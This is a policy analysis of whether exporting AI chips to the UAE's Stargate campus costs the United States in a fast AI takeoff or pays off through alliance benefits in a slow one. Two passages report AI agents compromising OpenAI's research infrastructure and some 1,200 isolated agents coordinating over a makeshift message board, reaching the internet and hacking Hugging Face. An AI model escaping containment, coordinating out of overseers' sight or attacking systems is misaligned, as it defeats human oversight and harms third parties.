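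The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10%. The wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimates could be badly off if it had changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both wrote with others, calls their findings inconclusive.

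Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that the objection that compute will limit progress is weaker than it looks. If AI research resembled the industries that economists have measured, unlimited AI researchers using today's chips could make progress between 2 and 100 times as fast as it is now. Davidson thinks the maximum is most likely above 30 times today's pace, and that a maximum below 10 is implausible. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. Davidson argues that if the number of such experiments limited progress, algorithms would have improved more slowly.

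I expect this dispute to affect the likelihood of a takeoff more than the value of α. If experiments limit research, a takeoff is less likely, but research speed during one would be proportional to compute. Research speed would also depend on compute if thinking is the limit, because the thinking runs on chips too. Either way, α is close to 1 before allowing for duplicated work, as long as developers keep their largest training runs at the planned size.

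There are reasons to choose a lower or higher α. Some steps take the same time however many chips a developer has. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, an explosion can settle into steady growth, though at machine speed. If these fixed-length steps took up most of the development time, α would be close to zero. Training runs can last three months or more, but their length is only partly fixed because more chips can shorten them.

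A higher estimate follows from the historical figures used in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), in which research speed varies as research labor to the power 1.4. If AI supplied all the labor, a 1% loss of chips would slow research by 1.4%, and the 2% loss would delay it by about ten days over a year. But those figures come from years when compute was also growing fast, so they may attribute to researchers gains that came from chips. They also measure labor by counting the people who published papers. An α of 1.4 is best treated as an upper limit.

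Algorithms that help only in large training runs could also raise α, because a developer with fewer chips would gain less from its ideas. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that such algorithms make an explosion less likely but judges the effect small. Davidson bases this judgment on a guess about how AI companies measure their own progress, and asks them to publish the data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers whether algorithms would have improved more slowly without the data center boom. If they would have, compute has mattered more than its share of research budgets suggests.

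Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, yet he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning, though a commenter there notes that the largest models may have used more.

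That is little compute compared with what Stargate UAE could supply. Epoch AI rates the full gigawatt at 4 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second. At 30% of that speed, it could carry out 10^26 operations in about a day, and the first 200 MW could do so in about eight days. If American developers lost the site, they could therefore still train a frontier model. The loss would mostly reduce how many experiments and AI agents they could run. A host that seized the site would have enough compute to train such a model, but would also need the algorithms and data.

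### How much of the research AI already does

An α near 1 applies only once AI does most of the research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Chan et al., 2026) estimates that AI led 1% of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only at a high level. Anthropic's own models supply the ratings, so the trend is more informative than the exact level.

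OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Until June, they had worked less than the human researchers. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, two months after Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

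Hours worked are a poor measure of progress because an agent can spend a day on something that doesn't matter. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from earlier that year, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at both companies by a factor of about 1.6.

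Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to boost research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 has added about 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds the same amount. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at similar rates. To sustain the acceleration, each 6.5-point gain would therefore have to multiply research effort by about 2.7, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

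Even the fourfold estimate doesn't reach that threshold, because it averages about 9% a point over the 16 points that Claude models gained after February 2025. But later models probably help more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The evidence therefore supports an α of 0.5 to 0.7 for now, rising toward 1 if the automation continues.

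*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labor can substitute for human labor in research, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion therefore can't be used to estimate the opportunity cost of exporting a chip.

### When a few days matter

The delays are short compared with the American lead over China. That lead can't be measured directly, but a rough substitute is the gap between the best open models, most of which are Chinese, and the best closed ones, which are American. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 Epoch AI finding that this gap was four months. The middle delay for the full gigawatt is 2% of that, and the eight-day delay is less than 7%. Unreleased models on either side could make the true lead longer or shorter. Still, losing Stargate UAE would change which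 country reached a given AI capability first only if China was already within about a week of the United States.

In a takeoff, much more can happen in that week. Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software might improve after full automation if compute and other bottlenecks didn't slow it. The first doubling of efficiency takes four and a half months, and each later one takes about three-quarters as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today. If α is 1, a 2% loss from the start stretches that period by about ten days, which at ten times the speed is more than three months of progress at today's pace. In the middle case, the three-day delay is equivalent to about a month of progress at today's pace.

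A delay of a few days could matter a great deal to someone who needs a specific capability by a specific date, such as a defender facing a new kind of cyberattack. It is less likely to decide a race, because a rival four months behind would still be nearly four months behind, and the leader would make enormous progress in those months. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use an explosion in AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which could tempt rivals to strike first. A few days would seldom determine whether a state's lead was large enough to do this.

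The loss could be much larger for one company. If OpenAI keeps its December 2025 share of the five leading developers' compute, it will have about 11 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, and the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE will equal 18% of that total. If d is 0.6 and OpenAI has no access to Stargate UAE, it would lose 11% of its compute, which would set it back about a month and a half.

If OpenAI was ahead at the time, its delay would also set the United States back, but by no more than OpenAI's lead over the next American developer. If Anthropic or Google DeepMind was three weeks behind, the American frontier would slip by at most three weeks. OpenAI could also try to rent chips from other American companies. The danger would be greatest if the US government had concentrated its AI effort in a single lab that depended on Abu Dhabi, because no second lab would be close behind.

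The averages also assume that a developer spreads the loss evenly over everything it does. If it can't reduce service to customers, research has to absorb the whole loss. For a company that uses half its compute for research, a 2% shortfall in total compute becomes a 4% shortfall in research compute, and the delay in a takeoff roughly doubles. A company willing to turn customers away could protect its research completely and lose revenue instead.

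A sudden cutoff would also cause some disruption. In July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down the service it used to run training. Its compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to tighter restrictions. In August, new security rules reduced the chips assigned to its most capable model, Astra, by a further 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Developers can evidently reassign chips quickly, but replacing lost chips is harder, and the delay formulas leave out the time spent reorganizing.

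Estimating only the delay to research would leave out compute's other uses in a crisis. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's present chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's models. The figure could be ten times too high or too low. If it is right, 1% of those chips would do the work of 200,000 people, and a government might prefer to use that labor to repair vulnerable software.

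The American lead over China may depend more on what China gains than on what American developers lose. Suppose China has a tenth as much compute as American companies, growing at the same 2.5-fold rate. Losing chips equal to 1% of their compute would set American companies back four days. If the same chips reached China, they would add 10% to its compute and move it forward by 38 days. In this example, diversion to China would reduce the lead almost ten times as much as displacement from American companies.

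### Is faster American progress a benefit?

A lost day is a cost only if faster progress is good for the United States, and some leaders of American AI companies now have doubts about that. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Kaplan argues that AI must not improve itself without human oversight while researchers are unsure how to align it with human intentions.

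Chan and colleagues worry that defenses and oversight won't keep up. For example, AI could help design a virus that spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. People may also lose the skill to spot problems if they do less of the research. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a makeshift message board to coordinate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If faster progress makes such failures more likely or harder to contain, a few days' delay might be beneficial, and the opportunity cost of exporting chips could be negative.

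The best reply is that exporting chips is a poor way to slow AI progress, because the chips keep running. If OpenAI uses them in Abu Dhabi, progress hardly slows, and if G42 uses them for its own models, there may be another developer to worry about. American developers would lose part of their lead, which gives them time for testing or a pause. Developers can also use compute for safety research, and OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher will do some of it. That hope should get somewhat less weight, though, because when OpenAI restricted Astra, most of the freed chips went to training and experiments with other models, and there is no sign that safety research got a special share.

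Someone who wants AI to slow down also has a reason to care where the chips are. An agreement to limit AI development would need inspectors to know about every large cluster and governments to let them in, and each new host country adds a government that has to agree. Inspection is harder still because, by Kaplan's figures, clusters much smaller than Stargate UAE could train a model with 10^26 operations. But a known campus with American operators and monitored access would be easier to inspect than one the UAE built with chips from elsewhere. Wanting AI to slow down is therefore not by itself a reason to support or oppose the exports, and the few days of delay are a minor consideration either way.

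A slowdown agreement would also change the value of those days. Under a proposal by Pachocki that Kaplan discusses, each company would stop at agreed capability limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. A developer waiting at such a limit would lose time from having 2% less compute only if it would have used the missing chips for the safety research it needed to finish, rather than for training.

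## Estimating what the alliance is worth if AI progress is slow

If AI's effects build up over twenty years, it will hardly matter that they were delayed by two days, the middle estimate for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE. The benefits of exporting the chips could last much longer. Supporters expect four: customers who find it hard to leave American technology, wider use of that technology in countries that Gulf companies serve, fewer sales for Chinese suppliers, and closer security cooperation. The best evidence so far is narrower and shows that an Emirati company gave up Chinese equipment and investments to get American chips. Much of the rest depends on China becoming a large supplier, which looks unlikely before about 2030.

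### Why adoption could matter more than invention

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use and that keeps improving for decades, such as steam power or electricity. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom the Carnegie Endowment paper quotes, describe the effects of such technologies on the balance of power as "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". For example, factories had electric motors by the 1890s, but much of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around the motors. A country that invented the motor but didn't rebuild its factories would have gained little.

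Ding extended the argument in a 2024 book on three industrial revolutions. As the bank UBS summarizes it, Britain's early lead in steam power eventually gave way to American and German dominance. In EIG's interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding called China a "fast follower" in AI and said the belief that it was about to overtake the United States was an illusion. That weakens one argument for exports, because if China isn't about to take the lead, the United States has more time to sign up customers.

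Ding and Dafoe explain how a country grows stronger by using a technology throughout its own economy. That doesn't imply that the United States grows stronger when ministries in Abu Dhabi use AI. It does so only if the gains return to it as profits or influence, or if the partner grows stronger and stays on the American side.

The Gulf economies are too small for their own growth to matter much here. The UAE's annual output is about $550 billion. If American chips raised that output by 10% over a decade, the increase would be $55 billion, or about 0.2% of American output. A 10% increase in Japan's output would be worth around $400 billion. On Ding and Dafoe's theory, the Gulf states are therefore valuable mainly if they spread American technology to much larger populations elsewhere.

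### The British ban on textile machinery

Britain restricted exports of textile machinery from the late eighteenth century until 1843. Supporters of diffusion say the ban mostly kept British firms out of foreign markets and eventually gave other countries an advantage. Skilled workers got around the ban by emigrating. Samuel Slater helped build a cotton mill in Rhode Island from what he remembered of English machines, and William Cockerill made machines in what is now Belgium, where his family's firm became a competitor.

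AI chips are much harder to copy. Nobody can build a GB300 from memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, despite years of effort and large stockpiles of foreign parts.

The ban also didn't ruin British machine makers. After 1843, Platt Brothers of Oldham grew into the largest textile machinery manufacturer in the world. It sold machines to Japanese mills, among others, and by the 1930s Japan was exporting more cotton cloth than Britain. An opponent of chip exports could cite this as a reason not to equip future rivals.

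The point that carries over best is that a refused customer has a reason to develop a substitute. But China is the country developing substitutes for AI chips, and it would do so no matter what chips the Gulf could buy.

### Did the Gulf have another supplier?

The Trump administration justified the 2025 agreements partly by arguing that China would sell chips to the Gulf if the United States didn't. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), critics of the diffusion rule had made much the same argument about all Tier 2 countries.

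Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, had very little to sell in 2025. In July it was offering the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand small quantities of the Ascend 910B, an older model. The two Gulf states had just agreed to buy well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that the offer was in the low thousands of chips and that nobody in the UAE had shown interest. Huawei also offered remote access to a system with better chips, which it had too few of to export yet.

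Its output has grown since. Just Security cited projections of about 400,000 Ascend chips for 2025, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 that year and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million chips have only as much computing power as 880,000 H100s.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's August 2026 offer to Egypt | About 1,000 |
| G42's license of November 2025 | 88,500 |
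| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 253,000 |
| Huawei's entire output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| UAE's yearly quota, if all GB300s | 1.27 million |
| Nvidia's entire output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2028, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million |
| Huawei's output in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory | 12–18 million |

If Huawei had sent every chip it made in 2026 to the UAE, it would have filled about 70% of the quota. Supplying just G42's fifth of the quota would have taken 29% of Huawei's output, at a time when Chinese developers were short of chips.

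High-bandwidth memory is now the main limit on Huawei's chip production. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's logic dies, to have enough capacity by the end of 2025. But according to Epoch AI, only about 240,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind, and the rest depend on smuggled memory and a foreign stockpile that should run out this year. In November, The Star's *Huawei teases next-gen AI memory chip to take on Samsung, Hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei was about to release details of a memory chip that might surpass Samsung's and SK Hynix's current products. If Chinese factories can make it in large numbers, Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 is too low.

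Huawei's known offers abroad are still small. In August 2026 it bid to build data centers for the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips (Stan, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, 2026). Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would match about 400 GB300s. Stan also reported that no earlier export of Ascend chips had been confirmed, but the Middle East Institute cites a report by Malaysia's national news agency that Malaysia had already deployed Ascend servers. Huawei is also considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). Its next model, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

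The Gulf states therefore had no Chinese alternative for a gigawatt campus in 2025 or 2026, though they could probably have found a few thousand chips for government work. That could change by 2030. On Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output that year would be two to three times what the whole 5 GW campus would hold if it used B200s. A slow takeoff would last well beyond 2030, so the important question is whether agreements made now would still keep the Gulf states as customers then.

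### Switching costs

Switching costs can keep the UAE on American technology in 2030 only if they outlast the chips. The ones most likely to do so come from software, staff skills and cloud contracts.

Developers who train models find Nvidia's software hard to give up. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can, despite strong political reasons to use Huawei.

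Customers who only use finished models are easier to lose. A ministry that pays for a chatbot doesn't need to know which chip runs it, and it could replace an American model with a Chinese open one. Huawei might also compete on price. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, against $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much low-precision arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often determines how fast a model can write its answer. Supporters of diffusion may therefore be right about inference once Huawei has chips to spare.

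Rich customers can also pay to change suppliers if they have a strong reason. G42 reportedly removed its Huawei technology when its access to American technology depended on it. In 2020 the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, at an estimated cost of up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years in the 5G rollout. Both changes favored America, but a rich customer could leave American suppliers in the same way.

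American operators may give the United States more lasting influence than the chips do. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, argues that legal authority over US-based operators may be Washington's second most far-reaching tool for influencing AI abroad, after chip export controls. Washington would probably have to negotiate with host countries to use that authority. In the UAE, American companies are due to run four-fifths of the chips in the quota.

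The commercial gain is easier to estimate. At $40,000 each, 500,000 chips would bring in $20 billion a year, about 5% of the revenue that analysts expect Nvidia to earn this fiscal year. The assumptions behind the displacement estimates imply that only 0–20% of that is extra revenue while chips are scarce, so the gain is at most $4 billion a year. In a slow takeoff, chip supply would probably catch up with demand, and nearly all of the $20 billion could then be extra.

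### Adoption in third countries

MEI makes the fullest case that the Gulf could spread American AI to other regions. It proposes a Gulf "AI stack", a shared system of chips, data centers, energy, models and skilled workers that would serve the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia. Together, those regions have more than 1.5 billion people, and many of their governments can't afford large data centers. The Emirati AI minister has said that the UAE wants to provide solutions for countries that can't develop their own.

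Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* adds that China spends more government money than the United States on AI infrastructure abroad, and that Gulf funds could make up the difference by paying for data centers that American cloud companies then run. Its model is an investment by Microsoft and G42 in Kenya.

The United States benefits only if Gulf companies build these services, the services keep running on American technology, and the customers would otherwise have used Chinese services or none. The Kenya project is one case, and there is no public count of how many people in third countries use American AI because of a Gulf company.

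MEI forecasts that the Gulf will receive 5–10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade, which also looks high. JPMorgan forecasts shipments of 23.3 million chips in 2027, so even 5% would be about 1.2 million, more than twice the UAE's quota.

MEI lists Egypt among the neighbors that a Gulf stack would keep aligned with American technology. But when Huawei made its bid there, the State Department asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft for a rival offer, so Washington can evidently compete for such customers directly. It gained another way to do so in March 2026, when the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete AI packages for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). If direct offers work, the United States has less need of Gulf intermediaries, who would own the customer relationships and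 could take them to other suppliers.

Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes a less direct route, in which clear license standards show other emerging markets what they have to do to get American chips and so give them a reason to choose the United States over China. Malaysia is a difficult case for this view. According to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, the government was leaning toward Huawei in September 2026 for a national AI project worth about $494 million, though it had signed nothing. The United States didn't extend its license requirements to Malaysia until two months later, so the new rule can't explain that preference. The project is meant to give Malaysia more control over its data (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). Some governments may want a second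 supplier even when they can buy from the United States.

### Keeping Chinese suppliers out

The UAE's record on China is mixed. G42, which wanted American chips, sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The sales helped prepare the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. But the Emirati state kept the investments. A new investment vehicle took control of the stakes, and Lawfare reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls both that vehicle and G42.

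Giving up the Huawei equipment seems to have been a more genuine concession, and G42 made it while Washington was still withholding chips. Microsoft complained that licenses for its G42 partnership were slow even after G42 had made both changes, and Emirati sources said that China cited the delays as proof of American arrogance. G42 acted because of the prospect of getting chips, so exporting more than was needed to maintain that prospect may have gained the United States nothing extra.

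Other ties with China continued. When the 2025 agreements were made, Abu Dhabi's online portal for government services relied on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government build a data platform. In 2024, the investment arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Lawfare suggested making chip access conditional on replacing Chinese cloud services and limiting investment in Chinese AI companies. A full break is unrealistic, partly because China is one of the Gulf's largest trading partners. Just Security points out that much of the money the Gulf has promised to invest in the United States comes from selling oil to China.

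The United States may also be able to keep Huawei out by threatening penalties. In 2025 it warned that using the Ascend 910C anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. A Gulf bank or airline that depends on the American financial system would have to take the warning seriously, whether or not its government received Nvidia chips. If the threat is enough to keep Huawei out, the estimate should give the exports less credit for doing so.

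It isn't clear that the United States should want to stop Huawei's exports now. Chinese AI companies have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint, according to 2026 congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute. Every chip Huawei sold to Abu Dhabi would be one that a Chinese developer didn't get, so its displacement rate, in the terms used for American exports, is close to 1. If Huawei had supplied G42's share of the quota in 2026, Chinese developers would have lost 29% of its output. Shutting Huawei out of the Gulf helps the United States only later, when Huawei has chips to spare and would use the revenue from foreign sales to improve its chips and software.

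### Security cooperation and the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran was the first serious test of the partnership. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* reports that BIS tied the July easing of export controls to Emirati support for American security interests, including the campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury.

The order of events mostly suggests that the chips were a reward for this cooperation rather than its cause, since the UAE got easier access to them after it had helped. It had hosted American forces at Al Dhafra for years and became a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, eight months before the chip agreement. Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials had also lobbied for chips for years, and they went directly to the White House just after the campaign began.

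The UAE also had its own reasons to help, since Iran was firing missiles and drones at the Gulf and the United States was its main military partner. Other Gulf states cooperate with American forces without chip agreements of this size. The US Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain and the largest American base in the region is in Qatar, both under arrangements that are decades old.

A reward can still affect later decisions. Emirati leaders and other governments have learned that helping in a war can bring them technology they want. But that lesson will influence them only if helping continues to bring benefits and refusing has negative consequences. G42's temporary approval keeps some of that pressure in place until April 2027.

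India shows that such rewards can bring a country closer to the United States without making it give up its old arms supplier. Emirati officials pointed to India as a country that received better trade terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016. Washington eased India's access to sensitive technology in 2018, but India still took delivery of Russian S-400 air defense systems starting in 2021.

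The war is also weak evidence of what the alliance would be worth in a crisis over Taiwan. Iran threatened the UAE directly, so Emirati and American interests were similar. China buys Gulf oil and hasn't attacked anyone there. An analyst who values the alliance mainly for competition with China should give the Iran war much less weight than one who values it for Middle Eastern security.

Nor does military help prove that the UAE can keep a data center secure, as Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute objected in July.

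### How much depends on a few people

Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia in November 2026 tested how much the relationship depends on individuals. Huang had led the company's effort to sell chips to governments and knew Gulf leaders personally. Hancock asked two specialists what effect his departure would have. Mohammed Soliman called the ties "pretty solid and institutional" because the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments, though he thought they would lose some momentum. Sam Winter-Levy thought Huang's relationships would be hard to replace quickly, and expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but announce fewer new deals.

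The two mostly agree about existing orders but differ on how much new business depends on personal contact. A few weeks after Huang left, it was too early to tell. His departure gave members of Congress a new argument for adding chip controls to the annual defense bill.

The political relationship depends on even fewer people. On the Emirati side, the president's brother is national security adviser and also controls G42. That makes decisions fast, and a monarchy may keep the same people in office for decades. American governments change more often, and Just Security questioned in 2025 whether deals made so quickly would survive a change of party control in Washington. A deal whose benefits take twenty years to arrive would have to survive several such changes.

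### Exports to treaty allies

Exporting chips to Britain, Norway or Japan gains the United States less alignment, because these countries are already largely aligned with it. All three have a defense treaty with the United States and were in Tier 1 of the diffusion rule. Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks and Japan kept the company out of government purchasing, and neither did so in exchange for AI chips.

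The chips would also be safer in Norway than in the UAE. OpenAI's program for partner countries has included Stargate projects in both countries, as *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes. Suppose the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE were in Norway instead. If the displacement rate stayed at 0.6 and the usable share rose to 0.85, the top of the range for American-owned sites in the Gulf, the net compute loss in January 2028 would be 0.2% of American-owned compute instead of 0.6%. Norway is much less likely than the UAE to come under Iranian attack, so a usable share of 0.85 may be too low.

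The case for exporting chips to the Gulf depends on its alignment being uncertain enough for chips to change it. But a partner that chips can win over may also leave for a better offer. Exporting a gigawatt of chips to Norway gets the United States a small but reliable benefit. Exporting the same amount to the UAE might get it a much larger one, such as keeping Chinese equipment out of a regional hub for decades, but there is a real chance that the UAE changes course around 2030.

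Chip limits can also offend allies. The diffusion rule drew criticism from those it placed in the middle tier, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes an industry source who predicted that national limits would become a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusts each country. An ally that waits for chips while the UAE gets them may conclude that Washington trusts it less. The United States doesn't need chip exports to win Japan's friendship, but withholding chips could damage it. Under Ding and Dafoe's theory, Japan's use of AI matters several times as much as the UAE's.

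### The benefits ranked by evidence

| Benefit | Evidence that chip exports produce it | Would it count in a fast takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concessions on technology and security | Fairly good. G42 reportedly removed Huawei equipment and has agreed to monitoring, though its Chinese investments stayed under the same official | Yes. Monitoring and keeping China away from the chips would matter more than ever |
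| 2. Sales and switching costs | Good for customers who train models, weak for those who only use them. Few sales are extra while chips are scarce | Hardly. Revenue and habits build up too slowly |
| 3. Military cooperation | The cooperation is real, but most of it came before the chips and the UAE had its own reasons | Yes, if it continues. Bases and air defenses are useful at once |
| 4. Keeping Chinese suppliers out of the market | Weak before about 2030, because Huawei has few chips to export | No. Huawei's exports would leave Chinese developers with fewer chips |
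| 5. Adoption in third countries | Weakest. There are plans and a project in Kenya, but no count of users | No. It needs many years |

The first benefit doesn't require large exports. G42 made its main concessions before the 2025 agreements, when it had been promised far fewer chips than the UAE may buy now. The second and fifth benefits grow with the number of chips exported, but these benefits take years to arrive, and by then newer chips will have replaced the ones shipped in 2026.

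## Deciding without knowing which future is coming

In the middle estimate, exporting enough chips to fill the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would delay American developers by about two days in a fast takeoff that began in January 2028. If AI's effects build up slowly, the same export might bring customers and cooperation for many years. Officials must approve or refuse the export before they know which will happen, so they need to weight each outcome by its probability.

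### The break-even rule

Let L be what a deal costs the United States in a fast takeoff, B what it gains in a slow one, and p the probability of a fast takeoff. The expected cost is p × L and the expected gain is (1 − p) × B. They are equal when:

p = B / (L + B)

The deal is worth making if p is below that level. The break-even probability is 50% if L equals B, 25% if L is three times B, and 10% if L is nine times B. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either.

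This leaves out benefits that the deal would bring in a fast takeoff as well as a slow one, such as monitoring of G42's clusters and access to Emirati air bases. If C is the value of these shared benefits and B covers only the benefits that need a slow takeoff, the break-even probability rises to (B + C) / (L + B). If L is three times B and C is half of B, it is 37.5%. If C is larger than L, the deal is worth making whatever p is. But C should include only benefits that depend on the additional chips. G42's removal of its Huawei equipment shouldn't count, because G42 agreed to it when it had been promised far fewer chips.

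The net compute loss, s, matters at least as much as p. Suppose that L is three times B in the middle case for January 2028, that L rises and falls in proportion to s, and that there are no shared benefits:

| Case for the full gigawatt | s | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05% | 0.25 × B | 80% |
| Middle | 0.6% | 3 × B | 25% |
| High | 1.3% | 6.5 × B | 13% |
| High, with no access | 2.0% | 10 × B | 9% |

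Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than not could therefore still support the export if they also think American sites lack the electricity to run the chips.

The ratio of three is invented, and for Stargate UAE it may be much too high. If the slow-takeoff benefits are worth $100 billion, about five years of revenue from the UAE's full chip quota, a ratio of three would make L $300 billion. Each of the 2.2 days of delay would then have to cost about $136 billion, more than one and a half times the US economy's daily output.

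L could still be that large if a short delay might decide which country reaches powerful AI first. Suppose the American lead over China is equally likely to be any length from zero to eight months, so that the average matches the four-month gap Epoch AI measured between open and closed models. A delay of 2.2 days would then have about a 0.9% chance of eliminating the lead. For L to be three times B, being first would have to be worth more than 300 times as much as the alliance. Some supporters of control would accept that ratio because they think the first country to have such AI could gain a decisive military advantage, but people who expect a leader's advantage to be temporary would not.

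### What the forecasts measure

For Stargate UAE, p should be the probability that a fast takeoff begins while the exported chips are still a noticeable share of American compute, which is roughly between 2027 and 2030. None of the best-known forecasts gives this probability.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, strictly defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert put the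 median year at 2050 and the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, which implies an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039. The median for superforecasters was 2047.

A fast takeoff could start well before AI met that definition, since AI can speed up AI research without being better than most lawyers. On a survey question closer to fast takeoff, the experts gave an average chance of 11% that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to the rise of humans. The panel may also have been too cautious about the near future. In April and May 2026, its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year were between three and four hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the research group METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes.

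*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's August 2026 surveys, 91% of the company's responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Nobel-level discovery in chemistry wouldn't by itself start a takeoff, so the answers about people's own jobs are more useful. More than half of the staff thought AI would be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. Since the staff's work is building and selling AI, many of them are in effect predicting that AI development will be largely automated.

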